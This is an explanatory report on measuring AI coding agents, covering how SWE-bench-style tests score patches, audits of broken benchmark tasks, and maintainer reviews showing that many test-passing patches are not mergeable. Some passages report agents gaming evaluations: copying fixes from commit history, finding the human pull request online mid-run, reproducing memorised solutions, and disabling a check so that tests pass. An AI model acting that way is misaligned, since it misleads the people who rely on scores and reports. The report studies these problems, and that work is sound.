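# Proof-of-concept and production-complete work in measuring AI software agents

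## What coding benchmarks score and what finished software work includes

An AI software agent is a language model that works on a programming task in a loop, in which it reads files, edits code, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context. Researchers mostly measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks whose answers are scored automatically. In the best-known coding benchmarks, the answer is a change to an existing program, and the score comes from running tests on the changed program.

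Professional developers usually mean more than that by "finished". A change can work and still lack tests of its own, contradict the documentation, or fit the surrounding code so badly that nobody wants to maintain it. A proof of concept is code shown by tests or a demonstration to solve the central functional problem, whatever else it lacks. Production-complete work is ready to merge or release, and then to maintain, without substantial further work.

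### From a reported issue to released code

Software projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. Many open-source projects host theirs on the website GitHub. A change there typically starts with an issue, a ticket where someone reports a bug or requests a feature. A developer then writes a patch, a set of proposed edits to the repository.

In a well-run project, the patch includes tests as well as the fix. These are short programs that call the new code and compare the result with the expected one, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. If the change affects what users see, the developer also updates the manual and often the changelog, the list of changes that people read before they upgrade. The code then goes through automated checks. A formatter enforces a uniform layout, a linter flags suspicious or non-standard constructions, and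 a type checker looks for mismatched kinds of data.

The developer submits all this as a pull request (PR). Continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its tests and checks on each submitted change, reports any failures. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project and looks after them afterwards, reviews the code and often asks for revisions, sometimes over several rounds. If the maintainer accepts the result, they merge it into the main version, and users get it with the next release. The code may then stay for years, and other people have to read, repair and build on it.

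METR's *Research Update* (2025) contains a convenient checklist for the moment of merging. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its reviewers counted a pull request as mergeable only if it had none of five defects:

- missing or incorrect core functionality;
- inadequate tests;
- missing or incorrect documentation;
- linting, formatting or typing problems;
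- other quality problems, such as verbose, brittle or hard-to-maintain code.

Only the core-functionality item concerns whether the code does what the issue requested.

How much of the list applies depends on the project. METR drew its tasks from two large, mature repositories with hundreds of contributors, and noted that many software projects do not hold their code to the same standards. A one-off script to rename a folder of photographs is production-complete as soon as it works, but reviewers for a mature library would ask for many changes to the same code. Competent reviewers from different projects can therefore disagree about whether the same patch is production-complete. METR also said that documentation and formatting might matter less once agents do most of the work, but thought this somewhat unlikely because both seem useful in any project that grows.

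### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues developed the scoring procedure that many later coding benchmarks have kept. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and selected as candidates the roughly 11,400 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited at least one test file.

For each candidate, they then installed the old code, added and ran the tests from the pull request, applied the rest of the pull request, and ran the same tests again. They dropped a candidate if no test changed from failing to passing, if the installation failed, or if the tests called functions that the human solution had introduced, since an agent would be unlikely to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

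Each pull request yields two patches. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path form the test patch, and all other edits form the golden patch, the human-written reference solution. A corrected manual page or a changelog entry therefore belongs to the golden patch, but it does not affect the score because the grader only runs tests.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the pull request. It does not get the tests. When it has submitted its patch, the grader restores the old code, applies the test patch, applies the agent's patch on top and runs the test files. It then checks two lists:

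- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix. They indicate whether the agent's patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They indicate whether the agent's patch has broken something that used to work.

If F is the list of fail-to-pass tests and P the list of pass-to-pass tests, the score of a patch is

score = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes, and 0 otherwise.

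A patch that the grader cannot apply scores 0, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish partial outcomes in their analysis, such as a patch that keeps all old behaviour intact but resolves only part of the issue. The headline number is the percentage of tasks that score 1, and all these partial outcomes score 0.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its human solution changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that the grader runs only the test files that the human pull request touched, not the project's whole test suite. A patch can therefore break a part of the program that those files don't test and still pass. The grader also never runs new test files that the agent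 writes, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent wrote any or how good they are.

Hidden tests do catch some poor design. In an account of running the benchmark with its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the AI company Anthropic described failures in which the model applied a "bandaid" where the code needed deeper restructuring. But a test can catch a shallow fix only when the fix makes the program behave differently in a case the test covers.

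### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Most of the scores that AI companies have quoted come from two descendants of the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned subset of 500 tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. The screening removed about 68% of the tasks but did not change the scoring rule. Most of the remaining tasks are small. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. About 87% are bug fixes.

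Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, designed a benchmark to be closer to industrial work. It comes from the data company Scale AI and has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The public set has 731 tasks, a commercial set has 276 from startups' private code, and the company holds back the other 858 to check for overfitting. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, report that 14% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified required changes to more than one file, compared with 86% in the public set of Pro.

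Agents working on Pro also get fuller instructions. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, supplied the names of the functions and classes to create. Deng and colleagues based these requirements on the tests used for grading. This makes the tasks fairer, but the instructions are most complete for the parts of the job that the tests check and may omit the rest.

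Pro is scored like the original, with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, still defines success as a patch that applies and passes the associated tests. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

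### Two patches with the same score

An invented example shows what the score leaves out. A small Python library converts file sizes such as "10MB" into a number of bytes. A user opens an issue reporting that "10 MB", with a space, produces an error. Elsewhere, the library already has a helper function that removes spaces from text, and several other functions use it. The manual warns users never to put a space in a size.

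An agent finds the function that reads sizes and adds a six-line loop to drop the spaces. It tries "10 MB" by hand, gets 10,000,000 and submits the patch. The loop works, but it duplicates the helper function. The patch adds no test and leaves the rule against the space in the manual.

A second, more careful patch calls the existing helper in one line, adds two tests and a changelog entry, and corrects the sentence in the manual. In this example, the hidden tests match the SWE-bench median, with one fail-to-pass test for "10 MB" and 51 pass-to-pass tests for everything that worked before.

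| | Quick patch | Complete patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass tests passed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Pass-to-pass tests passed | 51 of 51 | 51 of 51 |
| Benchmark score | 1 | 1 |
| Tests added to the project | 0 | 2 |
| Removal of spaces | new copy of existing code | call to the existing helper |
| Manual | wrong | corrected |

The quick patch is a proof of concept, while the complete patch is production-complete, at least for a library with a manual and a test suite. Users of the quick version will still read that spaces are forbidden. If a maintainer later improves the helper, for example to handle non-breaking spaces pasted from web pages, the duplicate loop will not get the improvement, and somebody will have to find out why sizes behave differently from everything else.

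The missing test is perhaps the least obvious problem. SWE-bench grades the patch with a test for "10 MB" that the human contributor wrote years ago. In a live project, that test would not exist until whoever fixed the bug wrote it. If a maintainer merged the quick patch as it stands, a later rewrite could undo the fix while every check still passed. Writing tests was a real part of the original contributors' work. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which turns the same pull requests into a separate benchmark for writing tests, reports an average of 2.9 new test cases per pull request. An agent can get full marks on SWE-bench without writing any tests.

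### Three explanations for missing work

The quick patch may be incomplete because the grader did not count the missing work, the instructions left it out, or the agent was unable to do it. The table does not show which of these explanations applies, and more than one can be true at once. They call for different remedies, and much of the disagreement over what benchmark scores mean comes from failing to distinguish them.

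Documentation is free-form prose, and METR points out that it is hard to write test cases for it. The quality of an agent's documentation therefore doesn't affect its score on a benchmark that relies on tests. Reliance on automatic checks might also affect the agents themselves, because AI developers now do much of their training with automatically checkable rewards. METR suggests expecting models to become better at work that a program can check than at work it can't.

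Work that the instructions omit is just as easy to overlook. The user who reported the "10 MB" bug had no reason to mention the manual. Fattha and colleagues observe that issue texts rarely mention the documentation changes that a fix requires. They compared methods for predicting which files a fix must change, using 105 issues from three Python repositories. All of the methods largely missed new files and narrative documentation. Most of their agents ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result could reflect missing information in the issue text, the limits of the model, or both.

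For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' test-passing patches and, after an adjustment for noise in their judgements, would have rejected roughly half. Because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper tests or clean up, METR told the reviewers to disregard missing tests and deleted leftover debugging files by hand. METR explicitly does not claim to have found a limit on what the agents can do. It thinks better elicitation, meaning the work people put into prompts, tools and feedback to bring out what a model can do, would probably fix many of the quality problems. Elicitation can affect results a great deal. OpenAI noted that GPT-4, an older model, scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold.

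Showing that an agent could not do the work requires assigning it and checking the result. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this for user documentation. Agents received a code change or a reported gap in the documentation, decided whether the documentation needed an update, and wrote one if it did. Task-specific rubrics, which the researchers validated with project maintainers, set out what an acceptable update had to contain. The best agent, running Qwen3.8 Max, scored 47.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines the quality of the updates with the ability to leave documentation alone when it needs no change. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on quality alone, 44.1, and produced an update free of critical defects in 39% of the cases that needed one. Agents fairly rarely invented content. More often, they wrote plausible text that left readers unable to complete their task. In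 30.1% of the patches, the agent updated the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date.

So instructions alone did not close the gap for these models, at least in documentation. But the agents in DoGBench had only one attempt at each item, as in most benchmark results. A human contributor sees the CI failures, reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, and the golden patch is the pull request that results. OpenAI notes in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that people created these issues and pull requests for collaboration, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. In one scikit-learn task from the original SWE-bench, the developers settled on the wording of a warning during such a discussion. The hidden test requires that exact wording, but the agent never sees the discussion.

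Comparing an agent's patch with a merged human patch therefore means comparing a first draft with a final version. With the file-size library, a maintainer could reply that a helper for this already exists and that the manual needs correcting. A capable agent might fix both problems within minutes, but the maintainer would first have to read the patch closely enough to notice them.

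## Audits of issue-resolution benchmarks

The hidden tests should establish at least that an agent solved the core problem, but they sometimes pass a wrong patch (a false positive), usually because no test covers the case where it misbehaves. They also sometimes fail a valid patch (a false negative), usually because a test requires a detail of the human solution that wasn't mentioned in the issue.

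Both errors arise because the test writers wanted to check one particular patch and had no reason to consider how somebody else might fix the bug, or fail to fix it. In the file-size library, a single test for "10 MB" would accept a patch that crashes on two spaces. If the human contributor had written a new helper function and tested it by name, the test would reject every patch that solved the problem without that function.

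### Wrong patches that pass

To resolve one issue in the plotting library seaborn, agents had to make PolyFit, which fits a curve to data points, handle missing values in its inputs x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. The patch passed because the hidden test only used data with missing values in both inputs, but the patch fails when only x has a missing value.

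In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this patch by having a language model write extra tests. They ran the new tests on the golden patch and on the agents' patches, and read the code by hand wherever the two behaved differently. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found a bug in the grader. Its log parser misread test results that ran over two lines, which had put errors into the test lists of 271 tasks. Adding the new tests and fixing the parser together exposed 169 wrong patches. The effect on scores was small, with the leading agent dropping from 55.0% to 53.6% and into a tie for first place. But the method only works on tasks that at least one agent has already passed, and it depends on the model writing a test that exposes the error.

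In an earlier check, *SWE-Bench+* (October 2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues examined the patches of a GPT-4 agent, now long out of date, that scored 22.4% on Verified. They judged 12.5% of its passing patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. Discounting these, along with patches for issues whose text already contained the solution, lowered the score to 10.0%. Brand and Denain reject the last deduction because people who report bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. Without that deduction, the score would be about 17.4%.

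Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches from three agents that were among the best at the time. They first ran each project's entire test suite instead of only the files that the benchmark uses. This alone showed that 7.8% of the patches had broken something. (They ignored patches that failed only checks of coding conventions, such as trailing whitespace. That is fair in a study of correctness, though a maintainer would still want the whitespace fixed.)

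They then had a language model write tests designed to pass with one patch and fail with the other, and found that 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently from the golden patch. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they inspected a sample of 77 such patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behaviour. Extrapolated to all 877, this means about 11% of passing patches were certainly wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. If all the undecidable patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

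One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, creating a two-dimensional point with real coordinates produced an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The golden patch repaired the check instead.

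In 14 of the 22 wrong patches, the agent did what the issue asked but damaged something else. Another 6 were partial fixes. Many of these patches would still count as proofs of concept by this report's definition, but they are not fit to merge.

The largest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. To strengthen the tests, they had a language model first write tests for lines that the patch affected but no existing test executed. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and a new test to catch each one. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. In a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, a similar proportion needed stronger tests.

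It is harder to say how many of those rejections are fair. In one Django task, the golden patch converts a database password to text before passing it on, and 25 agent patches leave out the conversion. They pass the original test, which uses a text password, but fail the new one, which also uses other types. The request was to change how Django launches the PostgreSQL client, and a reasonable developer might not have thought of numeric passwords. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the evidence on this problem, notes that Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their own tests before the main evaluation and found 53 tasks with new tests tied to the golden patch's specific behaviour. They revised or removed those tests. Still, strengthening tests by consulting the golden patch risks rejecting correct patches as well as incorrect ones.

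### Valid patches that fail

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of its audit. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

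- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation and so reject other working solutions;
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for functionality that the task description does not mention;
- 5.1% had miscellaneous other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct solution. A user asked for pyreverse, pylint's program for drawing class diagrams, to read Python's type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The human contributor put part of the solution into a new function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue. If an agent writes code that reads the type hints correctly but puts it in an existing function, or in a new one with a different name, the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the patch scores 0. The task had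 passed both the original benchmark's filter for such names and OpenAI's screening in 2024.

Wide tests often arise when one pull request fixes several things. In a SymPy task, the original pull request resolved three issues with a function for modular arithmetic. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

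OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and audited it too in July 2026. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on Codex, the company's coding agent, ran tests and explored each repository several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

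The faults fell into four categories. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are the same faults as the first audit's narrow and wide tests. The third is low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The reviewers differed most on this category, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review for 4.1%. The fourth is misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

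One contradiction between a prompt and its hidden test was in a task from the OpenLibrary project, which asked the agent to convert entries in a book's table of contents to text. The prompt specified the format down to the spacing, and its example for a first chapter began with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test required two. An agent could therefore pass only by departing from the prompt.

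Faros AI, which sells a rubric-based AI judge for code, reports that overly strict tests were the most common fault in Pro. In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, it describes 152 patches that failed Pro's tests even though its judge had scored them above the average passing patch. A language model classed 23% of these patches as valid solutions with a different design from the official fix. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the result, and it attributes about a fifth of the disagreements to mistakes by its own judge.

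In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) built a program to search tests for names, file paths and exact texts that the task description does not state, and applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that an agent could not have inferred. The parts of a project with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. To check whether these names caused the failures, Ding withheld a single unstated name from the reference solution, and the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

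The problem is avoidable, though. Across four other benchmarks, Ding found such gaps in at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match the tests.

### How the choice of tasks changes the error rate

In June 2025, before OpenAI's audits, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 invalid because of unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests. If that rate of 35% holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved.

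OpenAI's 59.4% looks like a flat contradiction, but it describes a different set of tasks. A broken task is hard to pass, so broken tasks collect among the failures, and anyone who audits failures will find more faults than the benchmark has on average. If an audit covers a share *a* of the benchmark and finds a fault rate *r* there, and the rest has a fault rate *u*, then

overall fault rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

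OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks in Verified (*a*) and found faults in 59.4% of those (*r*). The overall fault rate is *a* × *r*, or 16.4%, if every task outside the audit is sound, and 20% if 5% of those tasks are also faulty.

| Audit | How tasks were selected | Examined | Faulty among those examined | Faulty in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | unsolved by all of five top submissions | 40 of 85 | 35% | 5–10%, extrapolated |
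| OpenAI, Verified | not consistently solved by o3 | 138 | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, Pro | flagged by an automated filter | 286 | 70% (agents and researcher) or 87% (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The actual disagreement is therefore between 5–10% and at least 16.4%. OpenAI's figure seems better supported, since its reviewers examined every task in a larger pool and had 64 attempts at each to draw on. Part of the difference probably comes from the standards used. Brand and Denain counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes, and they noted that a more lenient reader would arrive at a figure closer to 5%.

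All three audits are better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak, because a task with a weak test tends to produce passes, and auditors rarely investigate passes. OpenAI's filter for Pro examined tests and attempts across the whole public set, but it also relied on traces of failures, and no engineer reviewed the 445 tasks it left unflagged. Yu, Cao and colleagues started from passing patches and strengthened the tests for half the tasks in Verified.

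### Memorised and copied solutions

A model can also pass because the fix was in its training data. The repositories behind Verified and their fixes are public, so both can end up there. This contamination inflates scores even when the tests are perfect.

OpenAI noticed training-data contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of Django introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the golden patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier. These probes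 prove that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but they do not measure how much this exposure raised their scores.

Contamination also changes what a narrow test measures, because an agent can pass the pylint task by remembering the name `get_annotation` but fails if it works out its own solution. Ding found that hidden names favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, although removing the affected tests left the overall ranking mostly unchanged.

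In Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete golden patch. But some agents found the solutions during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding agent index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history.

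### Where Verified and Pro stand

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, and in July it withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a successor. Instead, it called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve.

Companies still report scores on these benchmarks, sometimes with warnings. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, notes that OpenAI reported a Pro score for GPT-5.5 at its launch in April 2026, with a footnote about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic attached a similar warning to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have also begun to quote internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. Ganhotra's main complaint about the two audits is that OpenAI published its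 conclusions without the labels for individual tasks, so other researchers cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish these labels and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

### What repaired tests would still miss

Weak tests, misread logs, memorised fixes and copied fixes raise scores, while overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts lower them. On Verified, the two groups of errors may be similar in size. The strengthened tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered the scores of the top 30 agents by an average of 14.6 points, and the faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit make up 16.4% of the benchmark. These errors do not simply cancel out, because agents pass some of the faulty tasks and the errors do not affect all agents equally. A difference of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better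 than another.

A pass is still fairly good evidence that the agent solved the reported problem. By Wang and colleagues' figures, between 69% and 89% of passing patches were correct, and several of the incorrect ones fixed the issue but broke something else. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Better tests can also cover some of what reviewers ask for. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) turned comments from real code reviews into additional tests, and 221 of 644 patches that had passed the functional tests failed the new ones. But even perfect tests of a program's behaviour would not score documentation or upkeep, and the quick patch for the file-size library would still pass them.

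## Maintainer review of patches that passed the tests

Someone has to read a passing patch as a maintainer would to find out how much work it still needs. METR first tried this in August 2025, when its own staff reviewed 15 pull requests from one model. In March 2026, it published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models.

### Eighteen issues from two mature repositories

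The first study used 18 issues from METR's trial with experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The maintainers who originally did the work took between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR chose only issues whose human solution came with tests, starting with the shortest.

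The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. The researchers prompted it to solve the issue, search the repository for context, test the solution, run any linting steps the project had, and open a pull request. The prompt did not mention documentation, and its only instruction about what tests to submit was to include whatever scripts the agent had used. The agent had internet access, and in several runs it found the human pull request on GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs.

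The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of the remaining runs (±19 percentage points). The researchers then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, skipping three for lack of time. None of the 15 was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
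| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or incorrect | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

(The 89% leaves out two tasks that needed no documentation.)

Every pull request had at least three of these problems, and three pull requests had all five. Apart from core functionality, the two columns are much the same, although a single run accounts for 25 points in the right-hand column. In this sample, at least, passing the tests was a weak indicator of the quality of the rest of the work.

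The prompt explicitly told the agent to run the project's linting steps, but about three-quarters of the pull requests still had linting, formatting or typing problems. Missing instructions can't explain these problems, though they may explain some of the missing documentation.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable. For the four that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours for the original work. This comparison is loose because the 1.3 hours is an average over all the issues, and the agent may have passed the easier ones. The reviewers were also not the original authors, and they described their estimates as very rough.

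### A function that passed all 26 tests

One stdlib-js issue was a request for a function called `sliceGraphemeClusters`, which returns part of a text. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The emoji of a family of four, for example, is stored as four emoji with invisible joiners between them, and JavaScript's built-in `slice` can split it. The new function had to count whole characters, so the second character of a text made up of a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand should be the pizza.

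The agent's function passed all 26 of the human contributor's tests, which covered ten categories of input, including Hindi and Chinese text and emoji with different skin tones. Like the human version, it finds the boundaries between characters, converts negative positions into positions counted from the end, and returns the text between two boundaries. The reviewers considered the two versions functionally identical.

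The reviewers still found four of the five problems. The library already has a function that counts grapheme clusters, which the human version calls, but the agent wrote its own helper, the same fault as in the invented file-size patch. The agent's code also checked the type of every argument, which the reviewers thought redundant. One line tests whether the number of characters is zero, which can never happen because the code has just added one to the number of boundaries. The tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. The reviewers estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

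Two other patches suggest that the test result is a poor guide to how much work remains. In a patch for a function that applies an operation to each item in a list, the agent's core code worked, but the reviewers estimated 30 minutes of repairs. A patch for the hypothesis library failed two tests because it ignored data generators that users had registered, yet the reviewers estimated that it needed only 20 minutes.

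### How much four passing runs can show

Zero out of four sounds damning, but it is a very small sample. If a share *p* of all test-passing pull requests is mergeable, the probability that four randomly chosen ones all turn out not to be is

(1 − *p*)⁴.

This probability is 66% for *p* = 10%, 6% for *p* = 50%, and 2.6% for *p* = 60%. A conventional 95% confidence interval includes every value of *p* for which the probability is at least 2.5%, so here it runs from zero to about 60%.

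The same calculation for all 15 pull requests, whether or not they passed the tests, gives an upper limit of about 22%. This agent is therefore unlikely to be able to fully finish even a quarter of such issues, but the results don't rule out that half of its passing patches were fit to merge. The defects suggest a lower figure than the count alone does, since every pull request had several problems and none was close to ready to merge.

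### Four maintainers and 95 issues

For the second study, METR recruited four maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The 95 issues make up 19% of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

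Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, the human solutions that their projects had merged years earlier. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the old repositories, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

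The maintainers reviewed several solutions to the same issue, so they might have become stricter or more lenient as they went on. The researchers found no sign of either.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, or about 32 of the 47. All of these had been good enough for the same projects once, so a rejection by these reviewers is evidently not proof that a patch is unacceptable. METR therefore divides every merge rate by the golden rate:

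adjusted merge rate = share accepted ÷ 0.68.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. The benchmark score needs no adjustment, because every golden patch passes its own tests.

Averaged over the five models, the benchmark score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the raw merge rate. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps. If *m* is the raw merge rate, then *m* ÷ 0.68 − *m* must equal the difference between the gaps, 10.7 points, so *m* is about 23%.

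| Average over five models | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Attempts that maintainers accepted | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 35 points | 24 points |
| Accepted share of passing patches | 39% | 58% |

On these figures, maintainers turned down 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment. METR's summary, "roughly half", lies between the two.

### Is dividing by 68% fair?

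The division is exactly right if reviewers make only one kind of mistake, and make it equally often for people and models: they turn down 32% of the patches they should accept, and never accept one they should turn down. But a reviewer who is unpredictable in one direction is probably unpredictable in the other. If reviewers wrongly accept a share *f* of the unacceptable patches, and *m* is now the share of passing patches they accept, then the true acceptable share *q* is

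*q* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (0.68 − *f*).

With *m* at 39% and *f* at zero, *q* is about 58%, as in the table. If reviewers accept one in ten bad patches, *q* drops to about 50%. In this respect, the adjustment overstates the agents' performance.

Other features of the study could have had the opposite effect. The maintainers may have recognised some golden patches, which are part of their own projects' history. Recognition would have raised the golden rate above the rate for unknown patches of the same quality, making the adjustment too small. Standards may also have risen since the projects merged the golden patches. This real change would be counted as noise, but the agents' patches faced the same newer standards, so dividing by the golden rate is a reasonable way to deal with it.

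The noise probably does not affect all patches equally. The maintainers rated the golden patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of their rejections probably concerned small points on which maintainers differ. Any reviewer would reject a patch that breaks the library, so those rejections need no correction for noise. A second measure in the study partly avoids the problem by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of golden patches met that threshold. The raw gap between the benchmark score and this more lenient measure was still 23.8 points.

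The golden rate is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and over that range the adjusted gap varies from about 16 to 29 points. Although its size is uncertain, the gap seems real, because it would disappear only if the true golden rate were 39%, far outside the interval.

The small number of reviewers adds uncertainty. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since only one person reviewed the pytest patches, nobody can tell whether agents write worse patches for pytest or this maintainer is strict.

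### Why maintainers rejected the patches

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The share of rejections for each reason varied by model.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | How the results differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | many more accepted, but also more with faults in core functionality |
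| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | few more accepted; many attempts now passed the tests and fell short only on quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |
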